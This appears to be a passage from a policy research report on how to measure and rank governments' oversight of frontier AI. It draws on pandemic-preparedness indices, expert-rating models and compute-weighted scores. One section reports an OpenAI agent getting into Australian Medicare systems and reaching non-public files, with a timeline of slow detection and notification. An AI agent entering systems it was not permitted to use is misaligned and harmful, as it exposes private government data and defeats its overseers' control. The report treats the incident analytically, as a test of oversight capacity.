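Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, tried to correct for differences in age between countries and for deaths that governments had missed. For 183 countries, they took estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. They divided these by the number of people who would have died if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. If American rates implied 20,000 deaths in a country and it had 10,000 excess deaths, its ratio would be 0.5.

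Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between score and excess death rate was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. After it, the correlation was −0.39. Allowing for income per person, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, where the world average ratio was 1.79. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the 2021 edition of the index, but they found nearly the same results with the 2019 edition, whose builders couldn't have known how the pandemic would go.

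*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the same reversal, which arose partly because better-prepared countries recorded a larger share of their deaths. Higher scores were associated with slightly more reported deaths in the first 300 days after a country's first case, though the association was not statistically significant. It became slightly negative when an estimate of unreported deaths was added. After a further adjustment for age, a 10% higher score was associated with a death rate about 10% lower, a result of borderline statistical significance.

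The later results still don't settle the matter. Three of the eight people who wrote the 2023 evaluation worked for NTI, which co-produces the index. More importantly, the result depended on using estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead. In low-scoring countries, the institute's figures are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. All three groups rely on statistical models where death records are poor, so the test of the index is least certain in the countries with the lowest scores.

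Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this uncertainty in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* by limiting their study to 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores again tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link was not significant in most years. The researchers concluded that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

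According to PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries. Island governments could keep the virus out by closing their borders, which may have mattered more than anything that raised a country's score.

The parts of the index also differed greatly in how well they predicted deaths. Ledesma and colleagues give these correlations with the age-adjusted ratio, before any allowance for income:

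| Part of the index | Correlation with excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Strength and quality of laboratories | −0.14 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

A general measure of how well a government works predicted deaths better than the whole index did, and much better than the items about emergency operations. Some of that difference may reflect wealth, but government effectiveness was still associated with lower mortality after adjusting for income. Despite having the highest overall score, the United States had only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries, and it ranked 30th among them on the category that includes government effectiveness. These results give some support to the IMF's choice to include government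 effectiveness in its AI index, at least as a guide to how a country would respond to a disaster.

### Why an AI index would be harder to test

Researchers studying COVID-19 could compare almost 200 countries. Probably fewer than six countries host frontier developers, so a similar test of how well states oversee those companies would have almost no data. Jang and colleagues had 59 countries and still found little once they compared similar ones.

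The pandemic also tested how well countries respond to an outbreak far more than how well they prevent one. Most faced a virus that had come from abroad, so their death tolls don't show whether they would have prevented an outbreak at home. Of the four abilities that matter for catastrophic AI risk, seeing what developers do, testing their models and stopping them are mainly ways to prevent a disaster.

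Suppose five countries host frontier developers, and each country has a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe every year under weak oversight and a 0.5% chance under strong oversight. The chance that all five go ten years without one is about 61% under weak oversight and 78% under strong oversight. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that these countries had strong oversight, even though strong oversight would halve the annual risk.

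Researchers could learn more from smaller events that require the same abilities, such as a breach a government has to detect or a model it tries to restrict. Two such events happened in June 2026.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, got into Australian government systems. One was a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) assembled a timeline from press reports and OpenAI's own account:

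| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets in | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier training and tests | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at the agency Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber threats | 89 |
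| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government.

Oxford Insights gave Australia 100 for Policy Capacity and 82.94 for Resilience about five months before the breach. Those scores are compatible with the breach, because a country can have a well-funded AI policy and still run a website with a security flaw, and security is only one part of Resilience. Neither score comes with a prediction, such as how many days a government should take to notice an intrusion, so one slow detection can't contradict either score.

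Much of the delay was also outside Australia's control. Nobody appears to have noticed the breach for about two months, OpenAI then took almost four weeks to send its email, and the agency took 12 days to ask for details. The second delay was due more to OpenAI, an American company, than to Australia. An index could record whether and how quickly a developer must notify a foreign government when its model enters that government's systems, but none of the AI indices in the earlier sections appears to do so.

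Even a clear failure would be weak evidence on its own. Suppose a resilient government would miss a breach like this 70% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time. Someone who had given Australia a 50% chance of being resilient should lower that only to 44% after one missed breach. To test the score properly, researchers would need data on many similar breaches in countries with high and low scores, including breaches that governments kept quiet.

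The public knows many details of this case because Australian ministers released OpenAI's email. A less capable government might never have found the breach, and a more secretive one might have hidden it. The incident indicators in AGILE and the Beijing group's safety index count known failures, so they penalise openness.

### The order against Fable 5

The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model six days before the breach and days after the model's release. An export-control directive told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on its staff (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic suspended Fable 5 but disputed the security concerns behind the order (Montti, 2026, *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*). The Commerce Department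 lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The episode is direct evidence that American officials can get a frontier model withdrawn at short notice. None of the national indices covered earlier appears to measure that power. The closest item is an export rule, since rescinded, that Stanford included in its count of federal AI regulations.

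However, the order came after release, so it doesn't show that officials could have stopped the model's training or its use inside the company. It worked because Anthropic controlled access to the model, and it would have done little about weights that anyone could download. Export controls also concern foreign access, so officials might need a different law to stop an American company from endangering Americans.

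A government can also have a power without using it well. The government interrupted a useful service for 18 days, which brought little benefit if Anthropic was right about the security concerns but may have prevented serious harm if the government was right. An index that gave points for the power to stop a model would score both cases the same, so it would also need to cover what evidence officials must have before they act and who can review their decision. As with the Medicare breach, one event can show that a government is able to do something, but not how reliably it would do it again.

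### How a ranking puts pressure on governments

A score that predicts disasters poorly could still reduce them if it pushed governments to prepare. The best evidence on whether rankings influence governments concerns the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, which compared how quickly and cheaply firms could complete official procedures, such as registering a company or getting a construction permit. The Bank put the data online in 2002 and published its first full ranking in 2006. A 2005 staff report explained the appeal of a single rank: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

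The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons argue that rankings work through social pressure. Even if the publisher cannot punish a government, investors, voters and rival officials can see the rank, and the government acts on what it expects them to think. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) tests this idea on the Bank's index.

In an experiment, 150 American investment professionals saw the same growth, inflation, unemployment and income figures for an unnamed emerging economy. The figures were real ones from India. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another learned that it ranked 130th, and a control group saw no rank. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend investing there, on a scale from 1 to 7.

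The group that saw a rank of 30 gave ratings 1.13 points higher than the group that saw 130. The control group, which saw no rank, gave ratings 0.98 points higher than the group that saw 130, but adjusting for the investors' backgrounds cut this gap to 0.59 and left it only weakly significant. The ratings from the group that saw 30 were just 0.15 points higher than the control group's, a difference that could easily be chance. So a bad rank seems to have put investors off more than a good rank attracted them. The experiment measured what investors said they would recommend based on very few facts, not what they did with real money.

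Doshi and colleagues also compared reforms before and after 2006. Starting a business was already getting easier around the world. After allowing for that trend, they found that the cost fell a further 5% or so and the number of procedures about 2%, but they found no clear extra fall in the number of days or the minimum capital required. They describe the effects as modest. The Bank had already been publishing data and partial rankings for several years before 2006, so the earlier period is not a clean baseline.

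By 2015, more than 50 governments had also set up committees that used the index's data to plan reforms. From 2007 to 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and they rose 11 places while the others fell 13. Governments that already wanted reform were probably more likely to set up a committee, so the committees may not have caused all of the difference. But the countries with committees also gained almost twice as many places per reform, 1.03 compared with 0.55, which suggests that officials chose reforms partly for their effect on the rank.

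India's government openly tried to raise its rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index. Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a target of 50th place and later 30th, and officials proposed changes that closely matched the Bank's indicators. India cut the time it took to register a business from 27 days to one and eventually climbed 30 places in a single year.

Such reforms may have helped firms, but a better rank didn't guarantee that they did. Doshi and colleagues describe research that compared the Bank's ratings of written rules with surveys of firms and found that some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. Critics also accused Georgia of gaming the index after its government set out to move from 100th place to the top 20 in two years. Governments could game an AI index based on written rules in the same way, for example by passing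 a law on model testing without hiring anyone to test models.

### How Doing Business ended

The ranking's influence also gave people a reason to tamper with it. In January 2018, the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the rankings to undermine Chile's socialist government, then retracted the claim. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa thought a conspiracy was unlikely but didn't consider the numbers credible.

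Stronger evidence of manipulation emerged after the Bank suspended the report in 2020 because of irregularities in its data. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and reported in September 2021 that staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition after pressure from the Bank's leadership, at a time when the Bank wanted China's support for a capital increase. The changes put China in 78th place instead of 85th. WilmerHale also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, denied wrongdoing. The Bank ended Doing Business in the same month as WilmerHale's report.

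Readers cannot easily judge a change of seven places from the rank alone. Oxford Insights moved the Philippines six places when it corrected its 2025 index, apparently to fix an honest mistake. Outsiders can tell an honest correction from a political one only if the publisher releases the underlying answers and explains each change.

Bad data in one index can also spread to others. The World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* notes that Doing Business data fed into several other influential indices, including the World Economic Forum's index of competitiveness. Some AI indices share data in the same way, so pressure on one publisher could affect several rankings.

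There is no public evidence of similar tampering with an AI index. But some publishers depend on the governments they rank. The centre behind the Fudan index relies on them for support, and the OECD relies on them for information. The pressure on publishers would probably grow if a low rank began to have consequences for governments.

### What AI rankings would encourage

Kazakhstan and the Philippines have both publicised their ranks in the Oxford Insights AI index. Both countries also had committees that used Doing Business data, and a Kazakh minister had promised to reach the top 30 in that ranking. There is much less evidence that AI ranks have changed policy. Governments can also more easily quote the AI score they like best, because no AI index is clearly dominant, whereas Doing Business attracted about 65% of the media mentions that Doshi and colleagues counted for eight competing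 indices.

If an AI index did become as influential as Doing Business, governments would probably look for the cheapest ways to improve their scores:

| Type of index | Cheap ways to gain points | Likely effect on control of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness and capability | Publish a strategy or subsidise data centres | More AI development, with little change in oversight |
| Counts of AI laws | Split one bill into several or pass narrow acts | Little, unless one of the acts covers frontier developers |
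| Rights-based scores | Issue guidelines, hold a consultation or set a small budget | Some new institutions, mostly for present harms |
| The Beijing group's safety index | Open an institute, sign a declaration or publish a plan | A real testing body, or an existing office with a new name |
| Expert panels | Disclose more and write more detailed documents | More openness, though practice may not change |
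| Scores for written rules, as in NTI's index | Pass the missing rule | New legal powers, which officials may never use |

Some of these easy steps could still be useful. An institute that a government opens to gain points may later hire good engineers, and a published plan gives journalists and legislators commitments to hold ministers to. India's shorter registration times helped firms whatever Modi's motives were. How often a government can gain points without reducing any danger depends on the choice of indicators. If a country could gain points only by practising how to halt a training run, even a government that cared only about its rank would have to hold the exercise.

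An indicator can also reward countries for hiding incidents. If an index subtracts points for reported incidents, a country that hid a breach like the Medicare one would score higher than one that released the email.

The governments that matter most for frontier AI may be the hardest to influence with rankings. Doshi and colleagues expected Doing Business to have the most effect on emerging economies trying to attract investors, and neither the United States nor China appears on their list of countries with reform committees. China led an effort to remove the rankings. Investors, whose opinions gave Doing Business much of its influence, might also push against strict oversight of AI, because they generally welcome fewer rules for business and oversight could delay the products of companies they own. Voters, insurers and other governments that would share the consequences of a disaster would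 be more likely to press for stronger control of frontier AI.

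## Estimating oversight quality from many experts' ratings

Researchers can use published documents to check whether an authority has the legal power to stop a frontier developer. The documents provide much less evidence of whether the authority would act in time, or whether its testers would notice a dangerous ability that the developer had missed. An index that covers the last two questions therefore has to rely on experts' judgement.

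Experts' ratings are hard to combine because a low rating may reflect a strict rater or a badly run regime. The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades, and the Global Index on Responsible AI uses one researcher per country, so neither method can reliably distinguish the two. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts about each country and uses a statistical model to separate them. More than 5,000 experts have contributed to its data on 182 countries (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, *Methodology*, 2026).

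### Why a plain average misleads

V-Dem's experts mostly choose from short lists of worded answers. V-Dem (2018) warns that one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "weakly", even if both see the same situation. Experts' answers often differ widely. Little and Meng calculate in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that the standard deviation among experts answering the same question is usually 20% to 25% of the scale, or almost a full point on most questions.

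Suppose experts rate oversight of frontier AI as weak (0), partial (1) or strong (2), and that its true quality lies on a continuous scale with the average regime at zero. A strict expert rates a regime partial if it is above 0 and strong if it is above 1. A lenient expert uses cut-offs of −0.5 and 0.5. If two regimes both have a true level of 0.7, the strict expert would rate the first as partial and the lenient expert would rate the second as strong. If both experts rate one of these regimes and the lenient one then retires, the regime's average rating drops from 1.5 to 1 without any change in oversight.

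A plain average also gives a careless expert as much weight as a careful one. For both reasons, Marquardt and Pemstein argue that it may summarize experts' ratings inaccurately.

### V-Dem's model

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, treat the quality of a regime as a latent variable, which nobody can observe directly. Each expert perceives it with some error and compares that perception with their own cut-offs. The probability that expert j rates regime i at level k or below is:

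Φ(τⱼₖ − βⱼθᵢ)

- θᵢ is the regime's true level.
- βⱼ is the expert's reliability, which is 1 divided by the size of that expert's typical error.
- τⱼₖ is the expert's cut-off between level k and the next level up, in units of that expert's typical error.
- Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

(Pemstein and colleagues write z for θ and γ for τ.) If β is zero, the formula doesn't depend on the true level, and the expert's ratings are just noise.

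Suppose both experts in the example have a typical error of 0.5, so β is 2. The strict expert's upper cut-off of 1 is two typical errors above zero, so it enters the formula as 2. The regime's level of 0.7 enters as 2 × 0.7, or 1.4. The chance that the strict expert rates the regime partial or below is Φ(2 − 1.4), or 73%. The chance that the expert rates it weak is Φ(0 − 1.4), or 8%, which leaves 65% for partial.

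| Expert | Cut-offs | Weak | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 and 1 | 8% | 65% | 27% |
| Lenient | −0.5 and 0.5 | under 1% | 34% | 66% |

Researchers use the formula in reverse to estimate the true level from the ratings. A "partial" from the strict expert suggests a level between 0 and 1, and a "strong" from the lenient expert suggests a level above 0.5. Although the ratings differ, together they suggest a level between 0.5 and 1. If the researchers knew both experts' cut-offs and reliability, and began by assuming that regimes' levels follow a standard normal distribution, their best estimate would be 0.7. They could be 68% confident that the true level was between 0.3 and 1.1.

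V-Dem publishes intervals like this one with its estimates. According to V-Dem's *Methodology*, when the intervals of two estimates don't overlap, users can be confident that the difference isn't measurement error. If a second regime had an estimate of 0.9 and an equally wide interval, its interval would overlap with the first, so the estimates wouldn't justify ranking one regime above the other. None of the AI indices in earlier sections includes a comparable warning about gaps of 0.2 points.

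V-Dem doesn't know its experts' cut-offs or reliability in advance, so it estimates them together with the true levels. An expert whose ratings don't follow the same pattern as the other experts' gets a lower β and less influence.

Pemstein and colleagues illustrate the benefit with ratings of political killings in the Netherlands. The experts disagreed so much that, with plain averages, the 95% intervals for the Nazi occupation overlap substantially with those for every other period since 1900. The full model's estimates are clearly worse for the occupation than for the other periods.

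### Shared cases and invented regimes

Researchers can't tell from one low rating whether the expert is strict or the oversight regime is poor, so they need different experts to rate the same cases. Most V-Dem experts rate only their own country, so V-Dem asks some of them to rate a second country over a long period, or several others for a single year.

Since 2016 it has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases with no country or date. Every expert can rate them without any special knowledge. Suppose the strict and lenient experts each read descriptions of three AI oversight regimes:

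| Level the designers intended | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Weak | Partial |
| 0.25 | Partial | Partial |
| 0.75 | Partial | Strong |

Both experts have read the same words, so the difference in their ratings has to come from the experts. The strict expert's lower cut-off seems to lie between −0.25 and 0.25, and the lenient expert's below −0.25. The strict expert's upper cut-off is also higher. With more descriptions, we could locate the cut-offs more precisely. Real experts make mistakes on vignettes too, so V-Dem's model treats their answers as evidence rather than exact measurements.

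Vignettes are hard to write. In 2018 V-Dem replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about 20% of the total, because experts who disagree about which of two invented cases is better provide little information about their cut-offs. Where V-Dem has too few shared cases, its estimates stay closer to an ordinary average of the ratings.

The correction doesn't always matter much. *Anchoring the Experts* (Bakker, Edwards and colleagues) used vignettes to test whether experts in different countries place political parties on the left–right scale differently, and found limited evidence that they do. But political scientists have used that scale for decades, while experts on frontier AI have had only a few years to agree on what good oversight looks like, so their cut-offs probably differ more.

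### Two questions about frontier oversight

V-Dem's experts mostly answer narrow questions, such as how violent an election was, and V-Dem then combines the answers into scores for democracy. An AI index could do the same. These two sample questions cover matters that public documents can't settle:

| Rating | Would public testers find a dangerous ability in a frontier model before its release? | Would an authority stop a frontier developer whose model it judged too dangerous? |
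|---|---|---|
| 0 | No, because they test no models before release | No, because it has no power to do so or would never use it |
| 1 | Only if the developer told them where to look | Only after the model had caused serious harm |
| 2 | Probably, if the ability was easy to bring out | Probably, but only after release |
| 3 | Probably, even if it took weeks of expert work to bring out | Probably before release, even if the developer objected |
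| 4 | Almost certainly, including in models that developers use only internally | Almost certainly, including during training or internal use |

Experts will still read "probably" and "serious harm" differently. A vignette for the first question might describe an institute with 40 engineers that gets every new model two weeks before release, lets developers choose which version to hand over, and last year found one dangerous ability that a developer had missed. If one expert gave it a 2 and another a 3, researchers could use that difference to interpret the same experts' ratings of the British or American institute.

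V-Dem's rule for combining scores would also suit AI oversight. Its index of electoral democracy is half a weighted average of five components and half their product, so a very low score on one component lowers the total more than in an ordinary average. The two countries in the first section's example tied at 70 out of 100 on an ordinary average. Under V-Dem's rule with equal weights, the country with almost no power to halt a dangerous model scores 0.39 out of 1 and the other scores 0.47.

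### Few regimes and few experts

V-Dem covers most of the world's countries over more than a century, while an index of frontier oversight might have only five regimes to rate. On a question with five possible ratings, researchers have to estimate four cut-offs and a reliability for each expert. If 20 experts rated five regimes once, they would provide 100 ratings, but the researchers would have 105 unknowns, five for each expert and one for each regime, so the results would depend heavily on the researchers' starting assumptions.

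The best remedy is to have the same experts also rate vignettes, which describe invented regimes. Eight vignettes would bring the total to 260 ratings for 113 unknowns, and the designers could spread them evenly from very weak to very strong. Adding dozens of real countries without frontier developers would help less, because most would get a 0 from everybody, which would only provide information about each expert's lowest cut-off.

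Another option is to ask for ratings every quarter. Five regimes would then produce 20 ratings a year from each expert, but most would repeat the previous quarter's. V-Dem counts any period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation, because otherwise its estimates would look more certain than they are. If only one of the five regimes changed during the year, and changed once, the 20 ratings would count as six observations. Quarterly ratings would be more useful for dating changes, though even they could miss a change as brief as the American restriction on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days. V-Dem lets its experts enter the exact date of a change, which would work better here.

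An index could also rate the European Union and American states such as California as separate regimes. This would add real cases and show which authority holds each power. The cases wouldn't be fully independent, however, since a Californian developer is also subject to federal law. Experts would have to rate only what each authority could do by itself, or they might credit California with federal export controls.

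One advantage of having only five regimes is that an expert on frontier AI could plausibly rate them all. That would give researchers the shared cases that V-Dem lacks, since a V-Dem expert on Cambodia usually can't rate Norway. Finding 20 experts who could do this well would be difficult, because few outsiders know both how to test a frontier model and how Chinese and European regulators work. It might be better to have engineers answer the question about testing and lawyers the one about stopping a developer.

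### Experts with ties, and secrets

Many of the best-qualified experts work for frontier developers, their investors or government institutes, or depend on them for grants. An expert who is lenient towards every regime causes little trouble, because the model can treat that as a difference in cut-offs, but leniency only towards the expert's own government is harder to correct. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may apply different cut-offs to different countries, and say they are considering how to extend the model to handle this.

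If one expert out of ten favours an institute that pays them, that expert's ratings will look unreliable and count for less, but if eight do, the two independent experts will look like the unreliable ones. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, cite an analysis of V-Dem's corruption ratings which found that experts who support the free market don't rate free-market economies as less corrupt. This is somewhat reassuring, although a salary is a stronger temptation than ideological sympathy.

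An index could require experts to declare their ties and publish its estimates with and without the ratings of those who have them. If Britain's score fell sharply when its institute's former staff were left out, readers would know that the result depended heavily on them. If the index also published each expert's ratings, removing the names might not keep the experts anonymous, because the field is so small that colleagues could guess who gave which rating.

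Secrecy is a different problem. V-Dem's experts already rate things that governments hide, such as political killings, and disagreement among them generally widens the interval around an estimate. But experts who have all read the same public documents may agree only because none of them knows about a classified testing programme, and the interval would then be narrow even though the estimate was wrong. V-Dem asks its experts how confident they are in each rating, on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI index should collect and publish these answers so that readers can distinguish a score based on 20 guesses from one based on knowledge.

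### When every expert makes the same mistake

V-Dem's model corrects for differences between experts, but it can't correct an error they all share. Since 2023 there has been a public dispute about whether V-Dem's data contain such an error.

Little and Meng collected facts that take little judgement to record, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether constitutions limit a leader's time in office. Most of these indicators showed little or no decline in democracy over the previous decade, while the average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates democracy, fell modestly. Leaders may now undermine democracy in subtler ways that don't show up in election results, or years of alarming news may have led experts to give harsher ratings. Little and Meng think the second explains at least part of the gap.

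Under the formula, if every expert raised their cut-offs by 0.3 and the researchers assumed that standards hadn't changed, every regime's estimate would fall by 0.3. The experts would agree with one another as much as before, so the intervals would not reveal the error.

Knutsen and colleagues, replying for V-Dem, concede that the model probably couldn't adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter at once, but they doubt that this happened. General pessimism should lower scores almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 democracy clearly declined in 32 countries, clearly improved in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Experts can also revise their old ratings, and one might expect pessimists to lower them. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed any past rating since 2019, and those who did weren't consistently more negative.

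They also object that a fact can be easy to record and still be a bad measure. For example, it is easy to check whether a country has "democratic" in its name, but this is a poor measure of democracy because North Korea's official name includes the word. The Argentine police unit that earned credit as an AI safety institution is a similar case.

*What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a rejoinder by Little and Meng, points out that none of the replies directly tested for a shared bias that changes over time. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) then reported an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed democracy had declined worldwide. About half answered a question about the global trend before rating their own country's trend, and the rest answered in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to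 1 (substantial improvement), the first group rated their own country 0.31 on average and the second 0.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thinking about global democracy first did make experts more pessimistic about whether local restaurants had improved, by a statistically significant 0.08.

The researchers conclude that experts can keep global pessimism out of judgements in their own field. This is good evidence against a large and easily triggered bias. But one survey question is a much weaker prompt than ten years of headlines, and both groups would have included experts who were already pessimistic when the survey began. The survey therefore doesn't settle whether experts' standards have slowly shifted together.

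An AI index would probably face a greater risk of shared error, because it would have fewer experts and they would mostly read the same reports. It could detect a shared change in standards by asking experts to rate the same vignettes every year. If they all gave the same invented institute a 3 in 2027 and a 2 in 2029, their standards would have risen. Higher standards may be appropriate as AI models become more capable, so the questions should specify whether to judge oversight against today's models or a fixed benchmark. But repeating vignettes wouldn't reveal a false belief that experts share about a real institute, because vignettes supply all the facts.

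Comparing experts' ratings with recorded facts would help show whether a change in ratings reflects a change in oversight. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues link observable facts about democracy to experts' scores. For frontier oversight, the facts might include how many models an institute tested before release and how many days it had with each one. If ratings fell while these numbers held steady, the index's builders would have reason to ask the experts why they had lowered their ratings.

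### AI models as experts

An index with too few experts might use ratings from AI models instead. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) tested two models on V-Dem's questions for 54 indicators in 171 countries. In October 2026, *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated almost the same test with three newer models. One of these, JEV, returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of text.

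| AI model | Test | Average correlation with V-Dem's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 2025 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 0.59 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2026 | 0.63 |
| JEV | 2026 | 0.68 |

The newer models did little better, even though they may have recalled some of the answers, which V-Dem had published before the models were trained. None of the three is among the most capable models now available, which might do better. All the models did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. Those ratings matter most for frontier oversight, where a model's knowledge could be out of date within months.

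In the 2025 test, each model also tended to err in one direction. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.28 points below the experts' on average, while Llama's were 0.5 points above and were too high in 97% of countries. Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the gap to about 0.1, but only because their errors happened to be in opposite directions, which nobody could have known in advance. V-Dem's method could correct a model that overrated every country by the same amount. But the gaps were largest for the countries that human experts also found hardest to rate, so a single adjustment wouldn't remove them.

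*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes treating agreement between independent models as a sign of reliability and having human experts concentrate on contested cases. That would save experts' time, but models trained on much of the same text can share errors too. Using models to rate frontier oversight also creates a conflict of interest, since several of the best models come from companies whose regulators the models would be rating.

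AI models seem better at reading documents than at answering from memory. When Denney and DiGiuseppe had GPT-6 Luna rate the sentences of 18 British party manifestos, its averages correlated at 0.98 with experts' placements on economic policy. Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose to use this strength by having AI models gather background information with references, which V-Dem's experts would verify. For an AI index, a model could list every published test report, legal power and enforcement order for each regime. The experts would then start from the same evidence, and readers could check it.

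## Weighting countries by frontier compute and developers

A single figure for the world has to combine experts' ratings of each country's regime. A plain average of all countries would barely change if oversight collapsed in the few that host frontier developers. An alternative is to weight each country by its exposure, meaning its share of the activity that could cause a catastrophe.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

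The best data on exposure concern computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026, so it may still be rising. A chart in the bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), based partly on Epoch AI's data, also gives a figure for the European Union.

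| Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Computing power, bank's estimate for 2025–26 | 75% | 15% | EU under 5%, rest 5% |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8, five others 1 each |
| Companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index | 5 | 3 | France 1 |

(The last row counts Google DeepMind as American, like its parent company.)

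China's share of computing power is especially uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese systems as lower bounds because so little is public. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip) by the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share could be from about 9% to 17%.

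Models are less concentrated than chips. Stanford HAI takes its count from Epoch's hand-picked list of models that advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or attracted many citations. The count changes as Epoch adds models. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), written days after Stanford's April report, gives 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, compared with 59 and 35 in a later version. The ratio hardly changed, so each country's share is safer to use than its total.

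A model count is still a crude measure of danger. OpenAI has 20 models on the 2025 list and Anthropic has 7, but that doesn't make OpenAI nearly three times as dangerous. South Korea's LG AI Research has four, as many as DeepSeek. Poleg, a commentator, instead added up the estimated computing power used to train the models on Epoch's list and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

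National computing power is also an imperfect measure, because frontier developers don't use most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that they used less than half of the world's AI computing power in May, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares may grow quickly.

### The weighted score

With exposure weights, the world's score is:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here wᵢ is country i's share of exposure, sᵢ is its regime score from 0 to 100, and Σ means adding up the results for all countries. The shares add up to 1. This is how it works for three countries:

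| Country | Share of exposure | Regime score | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40 | 28 |
| B | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| C | 10% | 90 | 9 |

The weighted score is 49, while the plain average is 63.3. The plain average is higher because it gives a third of the weight to the best regime, which oversees a tenth of the activity. Raising Country A's score by ten points would add 7 points to the weighted score, while the same increase for Country C would add 1. Either increase would add 3.3 points to the plain average.

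The weighted score S is the percentage of the world's risk that oversight removes, assuming that a country's risk without oversight is proportional to its exposure and that a regime score of 40 means oversight removes 40% of that risk. Country A then leaves 60% of its risk in place, which is 42% of the world's original risk (0.7 × 60). Country B leaves 8% and Country C leaves 1%, for a total of 51%, or 100 minus S. Country A accounts for over four-fifths of what remains. Someone who relied on the plain average would think that only 37% remained.

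Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. A regime's first few powers might remove most of the risk, or they might remove almost none of it until officials can stop a developer.

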